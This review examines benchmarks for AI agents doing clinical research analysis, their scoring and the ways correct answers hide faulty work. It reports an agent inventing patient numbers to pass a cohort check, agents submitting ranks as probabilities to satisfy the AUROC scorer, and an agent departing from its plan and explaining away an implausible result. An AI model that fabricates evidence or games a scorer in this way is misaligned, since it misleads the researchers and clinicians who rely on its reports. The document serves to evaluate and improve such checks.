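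The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of patients who have not yet had an event at each point in time, allowing for those whose follow-up ended early. The agent's estimate of the median time for an eye to reach good vision (70 letters on a test chart) was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every run. This included the runs that had lost 184 of the 5,978 eyes, so the median did not reveal the error. The agent lost these eyes by using a strict inequality, such as "more than" instead of "at least". It mostly avoided this mistake in runs with the detailed plan.

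But the agent made a different mistake in those runs. The supplied plan left the number of injections out of the formula for the Cox regression, the usual way to estimate a hazard ratio, and gave the reason. The agent included it anyway, and in four of the eight completed runs the ratio came out between 1.22 and 1.26. The published ratio was 1.43 for every five letters of better vision at the start, meaning that eyes with better initial vision reached 70 letters sooner.

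In one of these runs, the agent also divided the follow-up into too many intervals and produced 83,088 rows of data instead of 35,949. It reversed another effect, finding that eyes with better initial vision kept good vision for a shorter time, and explained this away as a paradox. A clinician might have noticed that this made no sense, but finding the cause required reading the code.

Two of the best plans led to some of the worst analyses. One of those analyses included the injections even though the agent's plan excluded them. With only nine plans, this may be chance, but it is a good reason to check the formula in the code as well as the plan.

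The published analysis also assumed constant hazard ratios, which the data contradicted, and didn't account for patients with two affected eyes. The agent copied this approach without testing the assumption. When the team later told it to run the test, it did so in 17 of 18 runs. An agent that corrected the model unprompted would have moved away from the reference result, as would one that corrected the immortal time bias in the albumin study.

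Keane and colleagues also asked Claude about the study without giving it the files, and it recalled the published figure of 5,978 eyes. In the runs with the selection error, however, it reported 5,794, which is good evidence that it calculated the number from the files instead of recalling it. They tested one older model on one dataset that people had cleaned by hand, so their results provide little evidence about how agents handle messy, raw hospital records.

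### Joining records, notes, ECGs and images

*ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on raw patient records from MIMIC-IV and its linked collections. Its 126 tasks combine tables, clinical notes, electrocardiograms (ECGs), chest X-rays and ultrasound scans of the heart. Each task focuses on one patient and supplies that patient's data and a comparison group. The tasks follow 20 templates, one for each combination of five kinds of analysis and four time scales, which range from a single scan to a patient's whole history. In one template, the agent uses data from the first 24 hours of an admission to predict whether the patient will deteriorate, and tests whether ECGs and X-rays improve the prediction.

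The files keep the original patient numbers and times, but the tables have not been joined. An X-ray may be listed with a patient number but no hospital admission, so the agent has to work out the admission from the dates. If a patient had two admissions and three X-rays, joining the admission and X-ray tables by patient number alone attaches every X-ray to both admissions and produces six rows instead of three. The code runs without error, but the analysis counts each X-ray twice. Reading the images is a smaller part of the work, because the files include labels and measurements taken from them.

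The average of 36.93 steps per run given in the abstract is the number of operations in the reference solution, such as matching a scan to an admission or fitting a model. The agent may need more or fewer turns. An average run took about eight minutes.

ClinLens gives two main scores. The first is the share of tasks where the agent's final answer is correct. The second, the strict pass rate, is the share where the agent also submits correct intermediate tables.

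| Model and scaffold | Correct answers | Strict passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex | 54.0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna in Claude Code | 21.3% | 7.9% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash in Reflexion | 18.1% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna in Codex | 15.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna in EHRAgent | 11.9% | 6.4% |

The best agent answered 68 tasks correctly but passed only 37 under strict scoring, so almost half of its correct answers came with a faulty analysis. The choice of model mattered more here than the choice of general scaffold. In Codex, replacing Luna with Sol raised the share of correct answers from 15.0% to 54.0%, while Luna's share ranged from 11.9% to 21.3% across the general scaffolds. Using more tokens didn't reliably improve results. Luna used at least 16 times as many tokens in Claude Code as in SelfDebug, a simpler scaffold, but had the same strict pass rate in both.

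#### Where the analyses first went wrong

The scorer checks each run in a fixed order: complete required files, the right patient, the right episode (an admission, an intensive-care stay or a scan), the right time window and a valid analysis. The table shows the results of these checks for 1,010 runs from Luna and Gemini, each in five scaffolds. It leaves out prediction tasks because the scorer's reports on them don't show every check.

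| Check | Runs that first failed here | Runs left |
|---|---|---|
| Complete files | 78 | 932 |
| Right patient | 33 | 899 |
| Right episode | 840 | 59 |
| Right time window | 2 | 57 |
| Valid analysis | 57 | 0 |

Agents nearly always found the right patient, but 83% of all runs failed at choosing the episode. For instance, agents attached one X-ray to several admissions or compared two heart scans that were not consecutive. Only 59 runs reached the next check, on time windows, and two of them failed it. Many of the other 840 may also have had the wrong times, so the low number of failures doesn't show that time windows are easy.

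So many runs fail the same check that it may be too strict, though the best agent's results suggest that it can be passed. GPT-5.6-Sol had 37 strict passes, and only 25 of the 126 tasks involve prediction, so at least 12 of its passes came from the kinds of task in the table. Zhu and colleagues also deliberately chose workflows that agents had found difficult. They have not yet tested human analysts on these tasks.

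#### Correct answers without a valid analysis

In one template, the agent has to group hospital admissions with similar features and report a label for the pattern it finds. The ten combinations of Luna or Gemini with a scaffold gave the correct answer in 55 of 60 runs (91.7%), but none of the 60 runs had a valid workflow. All 55 runs with a correct answer used the wrong set of episodes.

An agent can give the right label even when there are large errors in the data. Suppose the correct analysis finds three groups of patients with death rates of 5%, 8% and 20%. An agent that counts some admissions twice might get 6%, 10% and 17%. Every rate is wrong, but the third group's is still the highest, so the agent would correctly identify the group at greatest risk. Correct labels may also be lucky guesses, since agents without any data got up to 4.7% of all answers right. ClinLens's checks can't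 distinguish between these two explanations.

Across all 1,260 runs of these ten combinations, including prediction tasks, 194 answers were correct, and 83 of those came with a valid workflow. A task that requires a number within a narrow range would probably have fewer of these accidental successes than one that requires a label.

### Building prediction models

All 83 of those valid workflows were on prediction tasks. A prediction model estimates a patient's risk of some event, such as dying in hospital, from facts known beforehand. Agents may do better at this partly because they can set aside some patients whose outcomes they know, test the model on them and keep only the changes that help. They can't check an estimated treatment effect this way, because the true effect isn't in the data.

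The usual main score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For events that happen at different times, researchers use a similar measure called the concordance index.

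#### Beating standard models

*HealthAgentBench*, a broader suite of medical tasks, includes 11 in which the agent has an hour to build a prediction model. In six, it predicts whether a patient leaving hospital will receive a first diagnosis of a disease such as pancreatic cancer or lupus within a year. To pass, it must match the AUROC of a standard machine-learning model that uses counts of the events in each record. In the other five, it predicts how long patients with a particular cancer will live. To pass these, it must beat two standard survival models on all three of these measures: the concordance index, the error in predicted survival time, and the integrated Brier score, which compares the predictions with whether each patient was alive at a series of dates.

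| Agent | First diagnosis | Cancer survival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 11 |
| GPT-6-sol | 5 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 7 |

Every agent passed at least seven tasks, so building a competitive prediction model is now fairly routine for them. The score needed to pass differs from task to task, so a pass doesn't mean that the predictions are accurate. Sonnet 5.5 passed on high blood pressure with an AUROC of 0.746, against 0.673 for the standard model, but failed on pancreatic cancer with 0.898 because the standard model reached 0.920.

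In the survival tasks, ranking patients was easier for the agents than predicting when those patients would die. All 30 of the agents' models ranked patients better than both standard models. All five failures came from exceeding the limit on the integrated Brier score, where lower is better. In one of them, Opus 5 scored 0.257 on the patients it had set aside, within the limit of 0.261, but 0.268 on the real test.

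#### Calibration

A model can rank patients well and still predict risks that are badly wrong. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens. For example, about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk should have the event. In the invented example below, two models divide 100 patients into the same two groups.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
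|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 80 | 8 (10%) | 10% | 40% |
| Higher risk | 20 | 10 (50%) | 50% | 80% |

Both models have an AUROC of 0.72 because they rank the patients in the same order. But if doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, they would treat 20 patients using model A and all 100 using model B.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures this difference. The scorer sorts patients into groups by predicted risk and calculates

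ECE = sum over groups of (patients in the group ÷ all patients) × |average predicted risk − share who had the event|.

Model A's error is 0. Model B's is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.30.

In *Auto-MD-bench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured calibration in 15 prediction tasks from ten clinical datasets. They gave four agents, all using the model Qwen3.8 Flash, up to 12 hours per task. Two of the agents were Codex and Autoresearch, which is Codex instructed to make one change at a time and keep it only if it helps. The other two, AIDE and AI Scientist v2, are specialised research agents. For comparison, the team trained simple baseline models with fixed settings. The main score rescales each task's own measure so that an uninformative prediction scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

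| System | Main score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | 0.518 | 0.075 |
| Codex | 0.517 | 0.086 |
| Simple baselines | 0.487 | 0.027 |
| AIDE | 0.474 | 0.128 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 0.355 | 0.072 |

Codex and Autoresearch each beat the baselines on 14 of the 15 tasks, but their calibration error was about three times as large. (AI Scientist v2's low main score is partly due to 12 submissions with the wrong format, which counted as zero.)

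Two practices account for nearly all of the difference. The first, seen in 14% of the valid runs, was submitting ranks as if they were probabilities. If the agent ranked a patient's risk above that of 70% of the others, it gave that patient a probability of 0.70. These runs produced 75% of the agents' excess calibration error. One task was to predict whether patients with diabetes would return to hospital within 30 days, and only about 11% of them did. Ranks average 0.5, so submitting them for this task produces a calibration error of at least 0.39.

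Another 9% of the runs produced 18% of the excess. In these, the agent gave extra weight to the few patients who had the event, so that the model would learn more from them, but never corrected the inflated risks that resulted. The correction is straightforward, and weighted runs that made it had an average error of 0.008, compared with 0.160 for those that did not. Most of the other runs were calibrated about as well as the baselines, so the averages in the table reflect a minority of very bad models more than a general weakness.

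The instructions for the diabetes task asked for the probability of returning to hospital, but the agents gave ranks instead. Ranks are sufficient for AUROC, which the task named as the main score, so the agents met the scoring criterion without fully following the instructions.

#### Asking for calibration

Zhou, Zou and colleagues then repeated the diabetes task with two other objectives. One was the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0) and depends on both ranking and calibration. The other was AUROC and ECE together. The four agents produced 11 valid runs for each objective.

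| Stated objective | AUROC | Calibration error | Runs with an explicit calibration step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.676 | 0.172 | 1 of 11 |
| Brier score | 0.640 | 0.061 | 6 of 11 |
| AUROC and ECE | 0.683 | 0.016 | 10 of 11 |

Calibration error fell from 0.172 to 0.016, with no drop in AUROC, when the objective explicitly mentioned it. The agents evidently knew how to calibrate a model but mostly didn't do so when the objective left it out. The Brier score looks worse in the table only because two runs had serious modelling errors. The other nine runs had an average calibration error of 0.005 and an AUROC of 0.688.

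This experiment covers one dataset, with three attempts per agent, and the gain was uneven. AIDE's error fell from 0.440 to 0.022, while Autoresearch had already achieved 0.005 with the original objective. A better model may also make the instruction less necessary. With Gemini 3.8 Flash in place of Qwen, Codex had a calibration error of 0.029 across all 15 tasks, close to the baselines. Its main score hardly changed, rising from 0.517 to 0.520.

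The good results in *HealthAgentBench* are consistent with all this. Its six diagnosis tasks are scored by AUROC alone, so an agent could pass by submitting ranks. Its survival tasks do test the timing of deaths, and the agents had more trouble with timing than with ranking.

#### Other mistakes behind good scores

Code review uncovered further errors in Auto-MD-bench submissions that the main score did not reflect. Survival data include censored patients, whose follow-up ended before the event, so whether or when it happened later is unknown. In eight of 79 valid survival submissions, part of the model handled these patients wrongly, for example by treating them as if they had died. All eight still beat the baseline on the main score.

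Some agents also built models that used future data. In the sepsis tasks, the model must predict every hour whether an alarm is needed, using only the data available by then. Zhou, Zou and colleagues deleted the later part of each patient's record and reran the code for 13 submissions from AIDE and AI Scientist v2. In three of them, all from AIDE, the deletion changed alarms for earlier hours, so the original predictions had depended on later data that would not be available at the bedside.

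A model that works in one hospital may also do worse in another. On the sepsis task, Codex's main score at a new hospital was about half its score when the hospital stayed the same. The simple baseline's score fell just as much, so the drop is more likely due to differences between the hospitals than to anything the agent did. Scores for predicting deaths in intensive care hardly fell at new hospitals.

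Across all 15 tasks, the agents checked their model's performance by age or sex in only six of 168 valid runs. In every valid run on the four intensive-care mortality tasks, the model ranked patients by risk of death less accurately in the oldest third than in either younger group. The baselines had the same weakness.

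## What a correct answer proves

A benchmark counts an answer as correct when it matches the answer key. In research tasks, the key usually comes from a published paper or from code that researchers share, and either can be ambiguous or wrong. Even when the key is right, an agent can reach the right answer by a faulty method, as in ClinLens, where many correct labels came from analyses of the wrong hospital admissions. How much a success rate proves therefore depends on the quality of the key and on what the benchmark checks besides the answer.

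### How closely experts reproduce published studies

A published result is a fair target only if competent people can reproduce it from the published methods. *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data* (Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 150 studies, most of which compared drugs or other treatments. Six teams worked from the papers and their supplements without seeing the results, using the same databases and years of data as the original researchers. Agents tested on RWE-bench have much the same task.

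The last row of the table covers all 150 studies, and the others cover the 118 that compared treatments.

| Reproduction compared with the published study | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Effect estimates in the same direction | 82% |
| Estimates and confidence intervals on the same side of "no effect" | 61% |
| Overlapping confidence intervals | 86% |
| Effect ratios within about 10% of each other | 36% |
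| Effect ratios within about 22% of each other | 62% |
| One p-value above 0.05, the other at or below 0.01 | 16% |
| Study population less than half or more than twice the original size | 21% |

The correlation between the original and reproduced effects was 0.85, and the reproduced effects were not systematically weaker. Published ratios are therefore reasonable targets on average, but an expert who follows the methods carefully will still fail to reproduce a sizeable minority of them.

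These figures give a rough human baseline for RWE-bench, which requires ratios to match in direction and statistical significance. Under that rule, the experts would have matched between 61% and 82% of the results, while the best agent, Claude Sonnet 4, matched 60.3%. The comparison is loose because the studies and databases differ. The agent also had multiple-choice questions to guide it, but got no credit for ratios that stayed locked after a wrong choice. Still, the best achievable success rate on RWE-bench is probably well below 100%, especially since its tasks have about two ratios each and an agent must match them all.

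Most of the difficulty in reproducing a study comes from missing details. Wang and colleagues checked the reporting in 250 studies and found only three that required no assumptions about things like who was eligible or when follow-up began. One study reported that 97% of its breast cancer patients scored zero for other illnesses. The reproduction found 12%, because the standard score gives points for cancer itself. The original researchers had modified the score without explaining how, and leaving out the cancer points raised the figure to only 74%. Asking researchers for the missing details is unreliable. Wang's team wrote to those behind all 150 reproduced studies, and only 26 cleared up the open questions or approved the assumptions.

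The effect estimates agreed about as well when the studies' population sizes differed greatly as when they were similar. This makes published ratios more usable as answer keys, since a small difference in patient selection need not change the ratio much. But a matching ratio is therefore weak evidence that an agent selected the right patients.

A matching ratio also does not show that the finding is true. The team could closely reproduce a flawed study's result when the study described its methods clearly.

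#### Nine teams and one cohort

Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues (2023) looked only at patient selection in *Reproducible variability*. They chose a study of GLP-1 receptor agonists, a class of diabetes drugs, in patients who also had chronic lung disease, partly because it described its methods so fully. Nine teams, with 54 members between them, each spent a day building the group of patients who took these drugs. Every team included a specialist in the database tools and an epidemiologist or clinician. The organisers supplied the diagnosis and drug codes, so the teams could differ only in how they combined the codes.

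The reference was a cohort of 6,196 patients that the organisers had built with the original study's lead author. The teams' cohorts ranged from 2,159 to 63,619 patients. On average, a team matched the reference on four of the ten criteria. The organisers measured overlap as

overlap = patients in both cohorts ÷ patients in either cohort.

Scores ranged from 0% to 35.4%, with a median of 9.4%. Differences in cohort size limit these scores, so the largest cohort could not have scored above 9.7% even if it had included every patient in the reference.

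All nine teams agreed with the reference on only two criteria, the minimum age and the required year of earlier records. They had much more trouble with the criterion for having both diseases, which required one inpatient or two outpatient visits in the year before treatment, with diabetes and lung disease identified by diagnoses or prescriptions. The teams disagreed about whether a prescription had to be linked to a visit, whether both diseases had to appear at the same visit, and whether to count the day treatment began.

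This was a single study in which the teams had one day to work, although they considered that enough time. Ostropolets and colleagues also did not estimate the drug's effect in each cohort, so the nine versions might have led to similar conclusions. Their reference cohort may also not match the original. According to *Glucagon‐Like Peptide 1 Receptor Agonists and Chronic Lower Respiratory Disease* (2025), a later replication that had the original code, the published study included 4,150 patients on these drugs. Different versions of the database could explain part of the gap between the reference and original cohorts.

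Ostropolets and colleagues conclude that the authoritative record of a study should be its code rather than its text. *The reliability of replications* (2025) supports this with an experiment in which 85 teams repeated a social-science analysis. Teams with the original code matched the direction and significance of 95.7% of the results, and matched 76.9% of the numbers to the second decimal place. For teams with only a description, the figures were 89.3% and 48.1%. With the code behind each paper, benchmark builders could find the choices that a protocol leaves open and either specify them or accept more than one answer.

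### Ambiguous protocols and flawed reference code

Li and colleagues found an open choice of this kind in one of their protocols. That protocol describes a study of intensive-care patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and excludes those with "malignant cancer". Some patients have the diagnosis code V10.3, which records a personal history of breast cancer. A woman successfully treated ten years ago could have this code but no cancer now. The models differed on whether to exclude such patients, and the protocol does not specify which decision is right.

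This could make an agent fail the whole task, as an invented example shows. Suppose the original researchers excluded these patients and published an odds ratio of 1.15 (1.01 to 1.31), while an agent that keeps them gets 1.13 (0.99 to 1.29). A clinician would see no real difference, but the agent's interval contains 1 and the published one does not, so the ratio counts as wrong and the agent fails the task.

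Li and colleagues suggest that agents should report such decisions in detail so that the user can review them. RWE-bench gives no credit for this, so an agent that points out the ambiguity gets the same score as one that never notices it if both produce the same numbers.

M4Bench's answer key comes mainly from public code. The code shows exactly how the reference values were calculated, but it may not do what a clinician would want. Two of the project's four clinicians reviewed each task, and they found several problems.

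| Variable | What the reference code does | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected infection | Counts a broad range of cultures | Can label too many patients as infected, which also affects the sepsis cohort |
| SOFA | Gives zero points to an organ with missing data | Can treat an untested organ as healthy |
| APS III, another severity score | Contains known discrepancies in the scoring of breathing and oxygen | Some values depart from the score's definition |
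| Dose of drugs that raise blood pressure | Converts five drugs to a common scale | Leaves out a sixth, angiotensin II |

Ill and colleagues kept the code as it was, because correcting it would have changed the benchmark's target and required them to rerun the affected tasks. They want future versions to include a second answer key, approved by clinicians, so that the benchmark can measure agreement with common practice separately from agreement with clinical intent.

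Keeping the flaws is defensible for comparing agents, since all of them are graded against the same key. It is a bigger problem for the experiment with written procedures, which draw largely on the same public code as the key. A procedure can raise an agent's score by including a convention that a clinician would reject. An agent that correctly included angiotensin II would probably lose points. The reviewing clinicians also co-authored the benchmark, and outside reviewers might find more problems.

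### Checking the patients behind an answer

A matching ratio can come from the wrong patients, so Li and colleagues added a separate check of the cohort. After the run, a program rejects cohort files that are empty, list more than 50,000 patients or contain a patient number not in MIMIC-IV. GPT-5 then reads the entries for up to 100 randomly chosen patients and decides whether each patient breaks the protocol's rules. A cohort fails if GPT-5 rejects more than 80% of the patients it checks.

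To test the judge, the team took 100 patients from each of ten cohorts that an agent had built, and two medical graduate students checked each patient's eligibility. Only 31 of the 1,000 patients were ineligible, too few for a good test. For each cohort, the team therefore created 40 ineligible patients by changing the records of eligible ones, for example by altering a laboratory value. Ten of the 40 altered records also contained misleading remarks, such as a note that the patient met all criteria.

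On average, GPT-5 accepted 93.1% of the eligible patients (its sensitivity) and rejected 90.7% of the ineligible ones (its specificity). It did much worse on some tasks. The table shows the asthma task, where it wrongly rejected almost half of the eligible patients, and the three tasks in which the students found real ineligible patients.

| Study population | Eligible patients accepted | Ineligible patients rejected | Real ineligible patients | Altered records |
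|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 51.7% | 99.2% | 0 | 40 |
| Heart failure (one of three tasks) | 89.9% | 68.3% | 21 | 40 |
| Brain haemorrhage | 99.6% | 85.1% | 7 | 40 |
| Acute pancreatitis (one of two tasks) | 99.7% | 93.0% | 3 | 40 |

The last three rows raise a doubt about the 90.7%, because the judge may be considerably worse at finding the mistakes that agents make than the ones the team planted. It rejected 40 of 47 ineligible patients in the brain haemorrhage task, 40 of 43 in the pancreatitis task and about 42 of 61 in the heart failure task. These are the totals one would expect if it had caught all 40 altered records each time and missed nearly all of the real mistakes. Li and colleagues do not publish the split, so other combinations are possible.

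The 80% threshold is also very lenient. With the judge's average error rates, a cohort would fail only if about 87% of its patients were ineligible. In the heart failure task, where the judge caught 68.3% of ineligible patients, even a cohort with no eligible patients would usually pass. Screening lowered most agents' success rates by only 2 to 3 percentage points, but a filter this weak would miss many bad cohorts. The judge also rejected some correctly selected cohorts because Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes saved a table of everyone it had considered, including patients it later excluded.

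The judge cannot detect patients whom the agent wrongly left out, because it checks only those in the file. If an agent wrongly dropped half of the eligible patients, the other half would all pass. Claude made this kind of error in the eye-hospital study described earlier, where its usual selection mistake was to leave out 184 eligible eyes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that finding omissions still requires people to audit the database by hand. A complete list of the right patients, such as the one in VTBenchmark, solves the problem, but someone has to build it first.

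### The case for scoring the process

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (*PLOS Medicine*, July 2026) argue for scoring the process because medical AI is shifting from models that do one task to agents that handle complex clinical workflows. They want benchmarks to assess clinical reasoning, safety and resource use. In patient care, a wrong step can do harm even if the final answer is right.

The best reason to check an agent's process in research is that a new study has no answer key. A research group that uses an agent on an open question can judge the result only by how the agent reached it. A benchmark that scores only results does not test whether the agent's work would hold up to such a review.

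Another reason, according to Li and colleagues, is that an intermediate result can change the meaning of the final one. Suppose a study finds that patients on a certain drug have fewer heart attacks. The researchers might also measure a negative control, which is an outcome the drug could hardly affect, such as injuries in car accidents. If the drug appears to prevent those injuries just as well, the patients who took it probably differed from the others to begin with. The estimate for heart attacks does not change, but it is no longer good evidence that the drug works.

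ClinLens shows that a correct answer can come from a faulty analysis. Its checks rejected the workflows behind 111 of 194 correct answers, including the 55 pattern labels based on the wrong episodes of care. Another 51 were prediction tasks in which the agent's prediction for the one patient in question was close enough to the reference to count as correct, but the model behind it performed too poorly to pass. In the other five, the agent broke the rules for making the prediction.

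The main objection to process scoring is that an analysis can often be done in several valid ways, and a strict checker may accept only one. Zhu and colleagues address this by fixing the definitions that determine the answer, such as the time window, and letting the agent choose how to implement them. They decided against using a judge to give an overall opinion of the analysis, because it would be expensive and hard to reproduce. They also argue that a plausible interpretation should not make up for an error such as using data from after the cut-off. Their approach works only if the instructions settle the definitions, so it would not help with the atrial fibrillation protocol, where the definition of cancer is itself in dispute.

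Process scores are also easy to misread. All 55 submissions that chose the wrong episodes also failed the checks on time windows and on combining different kinds of data, but the mistake in choosing episodes can cause all of these failures. Counting failed checks would make an agent that made only this mistake look much worse than one that made a single mistake late in the analysis.

The computation required is another obstacle. Screening the RWE-bench cohorts used about 200 million tokens, even though it covered only one scaffold and one of the three runs per task.

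### Answers reached without the analysis

An agent may also produce the right answer from memory, by guessing or from invented data.

#### Results in the training data

RWE-bench scores models on results taken from the abstracts of open-access papers, which the models may well have seen in training. Li and colleagues accept that this could inflate the scores, but argue that the models still differ clearly on the harder tasks and that none does well overall.

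This reply shows that memory is not enough to pass the benchmark, but not how much of the best agent's 39.9% is due to memory. Comparing models doesn't show this either, because a larger model may both analyse data better and remember more papers. Li and colleagues see RWE-bench as a place to develop agents before testing them on private databases. Good results on those databases would be much stronger evidence, since the answers would not have been published.

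Another possible control is to change the data so that the published answer is no longer right. Claude's selection error in the eye-hospital study accidentally had a similar effect, because Claude reported its own wrong count of eyes instead of the published count, which it could recall.

#### Renamed and restructured databases

M4Bench raises more concern about code than about published results. Ill and colleagues think models have probably seen the public code behind its answer key, and they used two kinds of control.

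The first was isolation. The agents worked in a sealed environment without access to the answers, and software later searched the logs for references to answer files and for outputs identical to those files. All 760 runs in the main experiment and its controls passed, as did all 560 in the later repetition with Claude models. This makes it very unlikely that an agent copied the answers during a run, but the model could still have learned them in training.

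For the second control, the team renamed the tables and columns in one copy of the database and reorganised them in another, without changing the patients' data in either. They measured how much the written procedures helped GPT 5.4 Mini on the 26 MIMIC-IV tasks. The gain was 0.135 with the new names (86% of the gain in the original database) and 0.110 with the new structure (70%).

Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on recognising the names or layout of MIMIC-IV. But the control cannot rule out reliance on memorised rules or data values. A model that has memorised the code for a SOFA score, for example, can still apply its rules once it has worked out which column holds which measurement. Ill and colleagues warn against treating the missing 14% and 30% as the share due to memory. The altered databases may be harder to use, and the runs with and without procedures took place in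 different months.

#### Runs without data

ClinLens has the most direct test for guessing. Zhu and colleagues gave five models the questions and the required answer format but no patient data. The models got 0% to 4.7% of the answers right and, because they had done no analysis, never passed the strict scoring. So for most tasks, the wording does not give the answer away.

Six tasks may be an exception. They produced the 55 correct pattern labels, none of which came with a valid workflow. They are among the 32 tasks about hospital admissions, which account for all the correct guesses, including six by Gemini-3.7-Flash. Zhu and colleagues do not report which tasks the models guessed correctly. If they were the six tasks behind the 55 labels, the label can be inferred from the question, and the 55 correct answers are almost no evidence of the agents' ability to analyse data.

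Zhu and colleagues also do not report a no-data control for the best agent, GPT-5.6-Sol, which answered 54.0% of the questions correctly. A stronger model might be better at guessing too, but guessing seems unlikely to account for more than a small part of its score.

#### Invented patients

RWE-bench's screening found 88 invalid cohorts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 27 of them contained patient numbers that the agent invented to pass the cohort check. Li and colleagues saw this only in that model, but consider it a serious risk because an agent may fabricate evidence to satisfy a formal requirement.

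Checking that every patient number exists in MIMIC-IV catches made-up patient numbers, but it would not catch an agent that listed real numbers with invented diagnoses. The judge would also miss this, because it reads the agent's file without checking it against the database. Comparing a random sample of the listed values with the original records would be a simple way to detect invented diagnoses.

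An agent could even get full marks for a result with invented data, because the scoring of the answers doesn't require the numbers to come from the database. In the study of low serum albumin, an agent that guessed "higher risks of both" could make up an odds ratio of 1.5 (1.2 to 1.9) for each and pass the rule for both. VTBenchmark's second run, on a copy of the database with new patient numbers, makes such fabrication much harder.

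## Range of tasks against realism of the environment

Checks against guessing, memorised results and invented data take a lot of work to build, so the benchmarks that have them usually cover only a few kinds of task. MedHELM covers far more kinds but gives the model no environment to work in. A benchmark can do well on some aspects of range or realism and badly on others.

A test is more realistic if the agent starts from raw data, has the tools an analyst would use, and faces a task as long as the real one. It also needs an answer key that competent researchers would accept, and someone the agent can ask when a request is unclear. A test can have a wider range by covering more kinds of task, types of data, hospitals, or stages of research.

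| Benchmark | Tasks | Data types | Hospitals | Stages of research | Tools and length | Answer key | Someone to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedHELM | 37 tests for 121 kinds of task | Text, records | Several | Fragments of several | None, one reply | Keys and a model jury | No |
| MedAgentGym | 72,413 from 12 datasets | Records, notes, biological sequences | Several | Queries, calculations, some analysis | Code, up to 15 turns | Stored outputs | No |
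| MedAgentBench | 300 from ten templates | Records | One | None (patient care) | Record system, a few steps | Expected answers and orders | No |
| PhysicianBench | 100 in 21 specialties | Records, notes | One | None (patient care) | Record system, about 27 calls | A specialist's advice, split into checkpoints | No |
| EHR-ChatQA | 366 | Records | Several | Finding patients and facts | SQL, a conversation | Fixed answers | Yes, a simulated user |
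| RWE-bench | 162 studies | Records | One | Patient selection to results | Database and R, 24 to 80 steps on average | Published results | No |
| ClinLens | 126 from 20 templates | Records, notes, ECGs, X-rays, ultrasound | One | Joining data, analysis, prediction | Code, about 37 operations in the reference solution | Reference solution | No |
| HealthAgentBench | 75 in nine categories | Records, text, X-rays, CT, MRI, pathology slides | Several | Data checks, calculations, prediction | Terminal, 2 to 35 minutes on average | Expert labels, planted errors, patient outcomes | No |

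*HealthAgentBench* includes a similar comparison, in which only HealthAgentBench ranks highest on both range and realism. It sorts realism into only three levels: answering questions, holding a conversation, and acting in a working environment. MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench therefore get the same realism level, although PhysicianBench's tasks are much longer. RWE-bench is not in the comparison, but it would count as covering just one kind of work, research, even though its tasks run from selecting patients to estimating an effect.

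### MedAgentGym

*MedAgentGym* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) converts 12 existing datasets to a common format so that developers can train agents on them as well as test them. Xu and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

Each task has a written problem, any data the agent needs, and a result that a program can check. It runs in its own container, a sealed software environment with the necessary packages installed. The agent writes code, sees the output and can try again, for up to 15 turns or 120 seconds. If the code crashes, a language model explains the error in plain words. Some of the original datasets had only a reference solution in code. The team ran these solutions and stored their output as the answer key, since different programs can produce the same correct result.

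The collection is less varied than its number of tasks suggests. About three quarters of the 72,413 tasks are questions to answer from a hospital database. Only 99 come from BioDSBench, the coding tests on cancer studies, and 18 involve building a prediction model. No task involves carrying out a whole study.

Letting models run their code makes the database questions more realistic. GPT-4o solved 43% of the EHRSQL questions in MedAgentGym, whereas no model scored above 0.32 in MedHELM, where models can't run their queries. The two suites may use different questions, but the gap is consistent with MedHELM's format understating what agents can do with a database.

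MedAgentGym also tests whether practice on many short tasks carries over to other work. Xu and colleagues collected 2,137 successful runs by GPT-4.1 mini. They trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B and a larger version, Qwen2.5-14B, first to imitate those runs and then to prefer successful code to failed attempts. They called the resulting models Med-Copilot.

| Model | Eight datasets used in training: before | After | Four other datasets: before | After |
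|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 16.9% | 59.9% | 20.6% | 20.8% |
| 14B | 20.1% | 66.4% | 27.9% | 27.9% |

The models improved by more than 40 points on new questions from the training datasets but hardly at all on the four other datasets. One of those four also consists of questions for a hospital database, but the 7B model gained only about one point on it. Much of what the models learned was probably specific to the format and conventions of the training datasets. More varied training might help, and these were small models from 2024.

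Li and colleagues also tried the larger Med-Copilot on RWE-bench, but left it out of the results along with the other medical models.

### HealthAgentBench

A team at Microsoft Research built HealthAgentBench to combine range with realism. In each task, the agent gets a few sentences of instructions, the raw files and a terminal, and has to work out its own approach.

The team accepts a task only if a model could not complete it from a single prompt. A pathology slide, for example, measures about 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, far too large to put in a prompt. The task must also use real clinical data, add variety to the suite and have an objective criterion for success. Guessing should rarely work, so the team excludes tasks with a single yes-or-no question. Each knee MRI task has six such questions, two for each of three patients, and random guesses would all be right one time in 64.

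Before adding a task, the team has several agents attempt it and reads the transcripts for shortcuts and ambiguous instructions. They drop any category in which every agent passes every task. This keeps the suite difficult, but the overall score therefore doesn't measure the share of healthcare work that agents can do.

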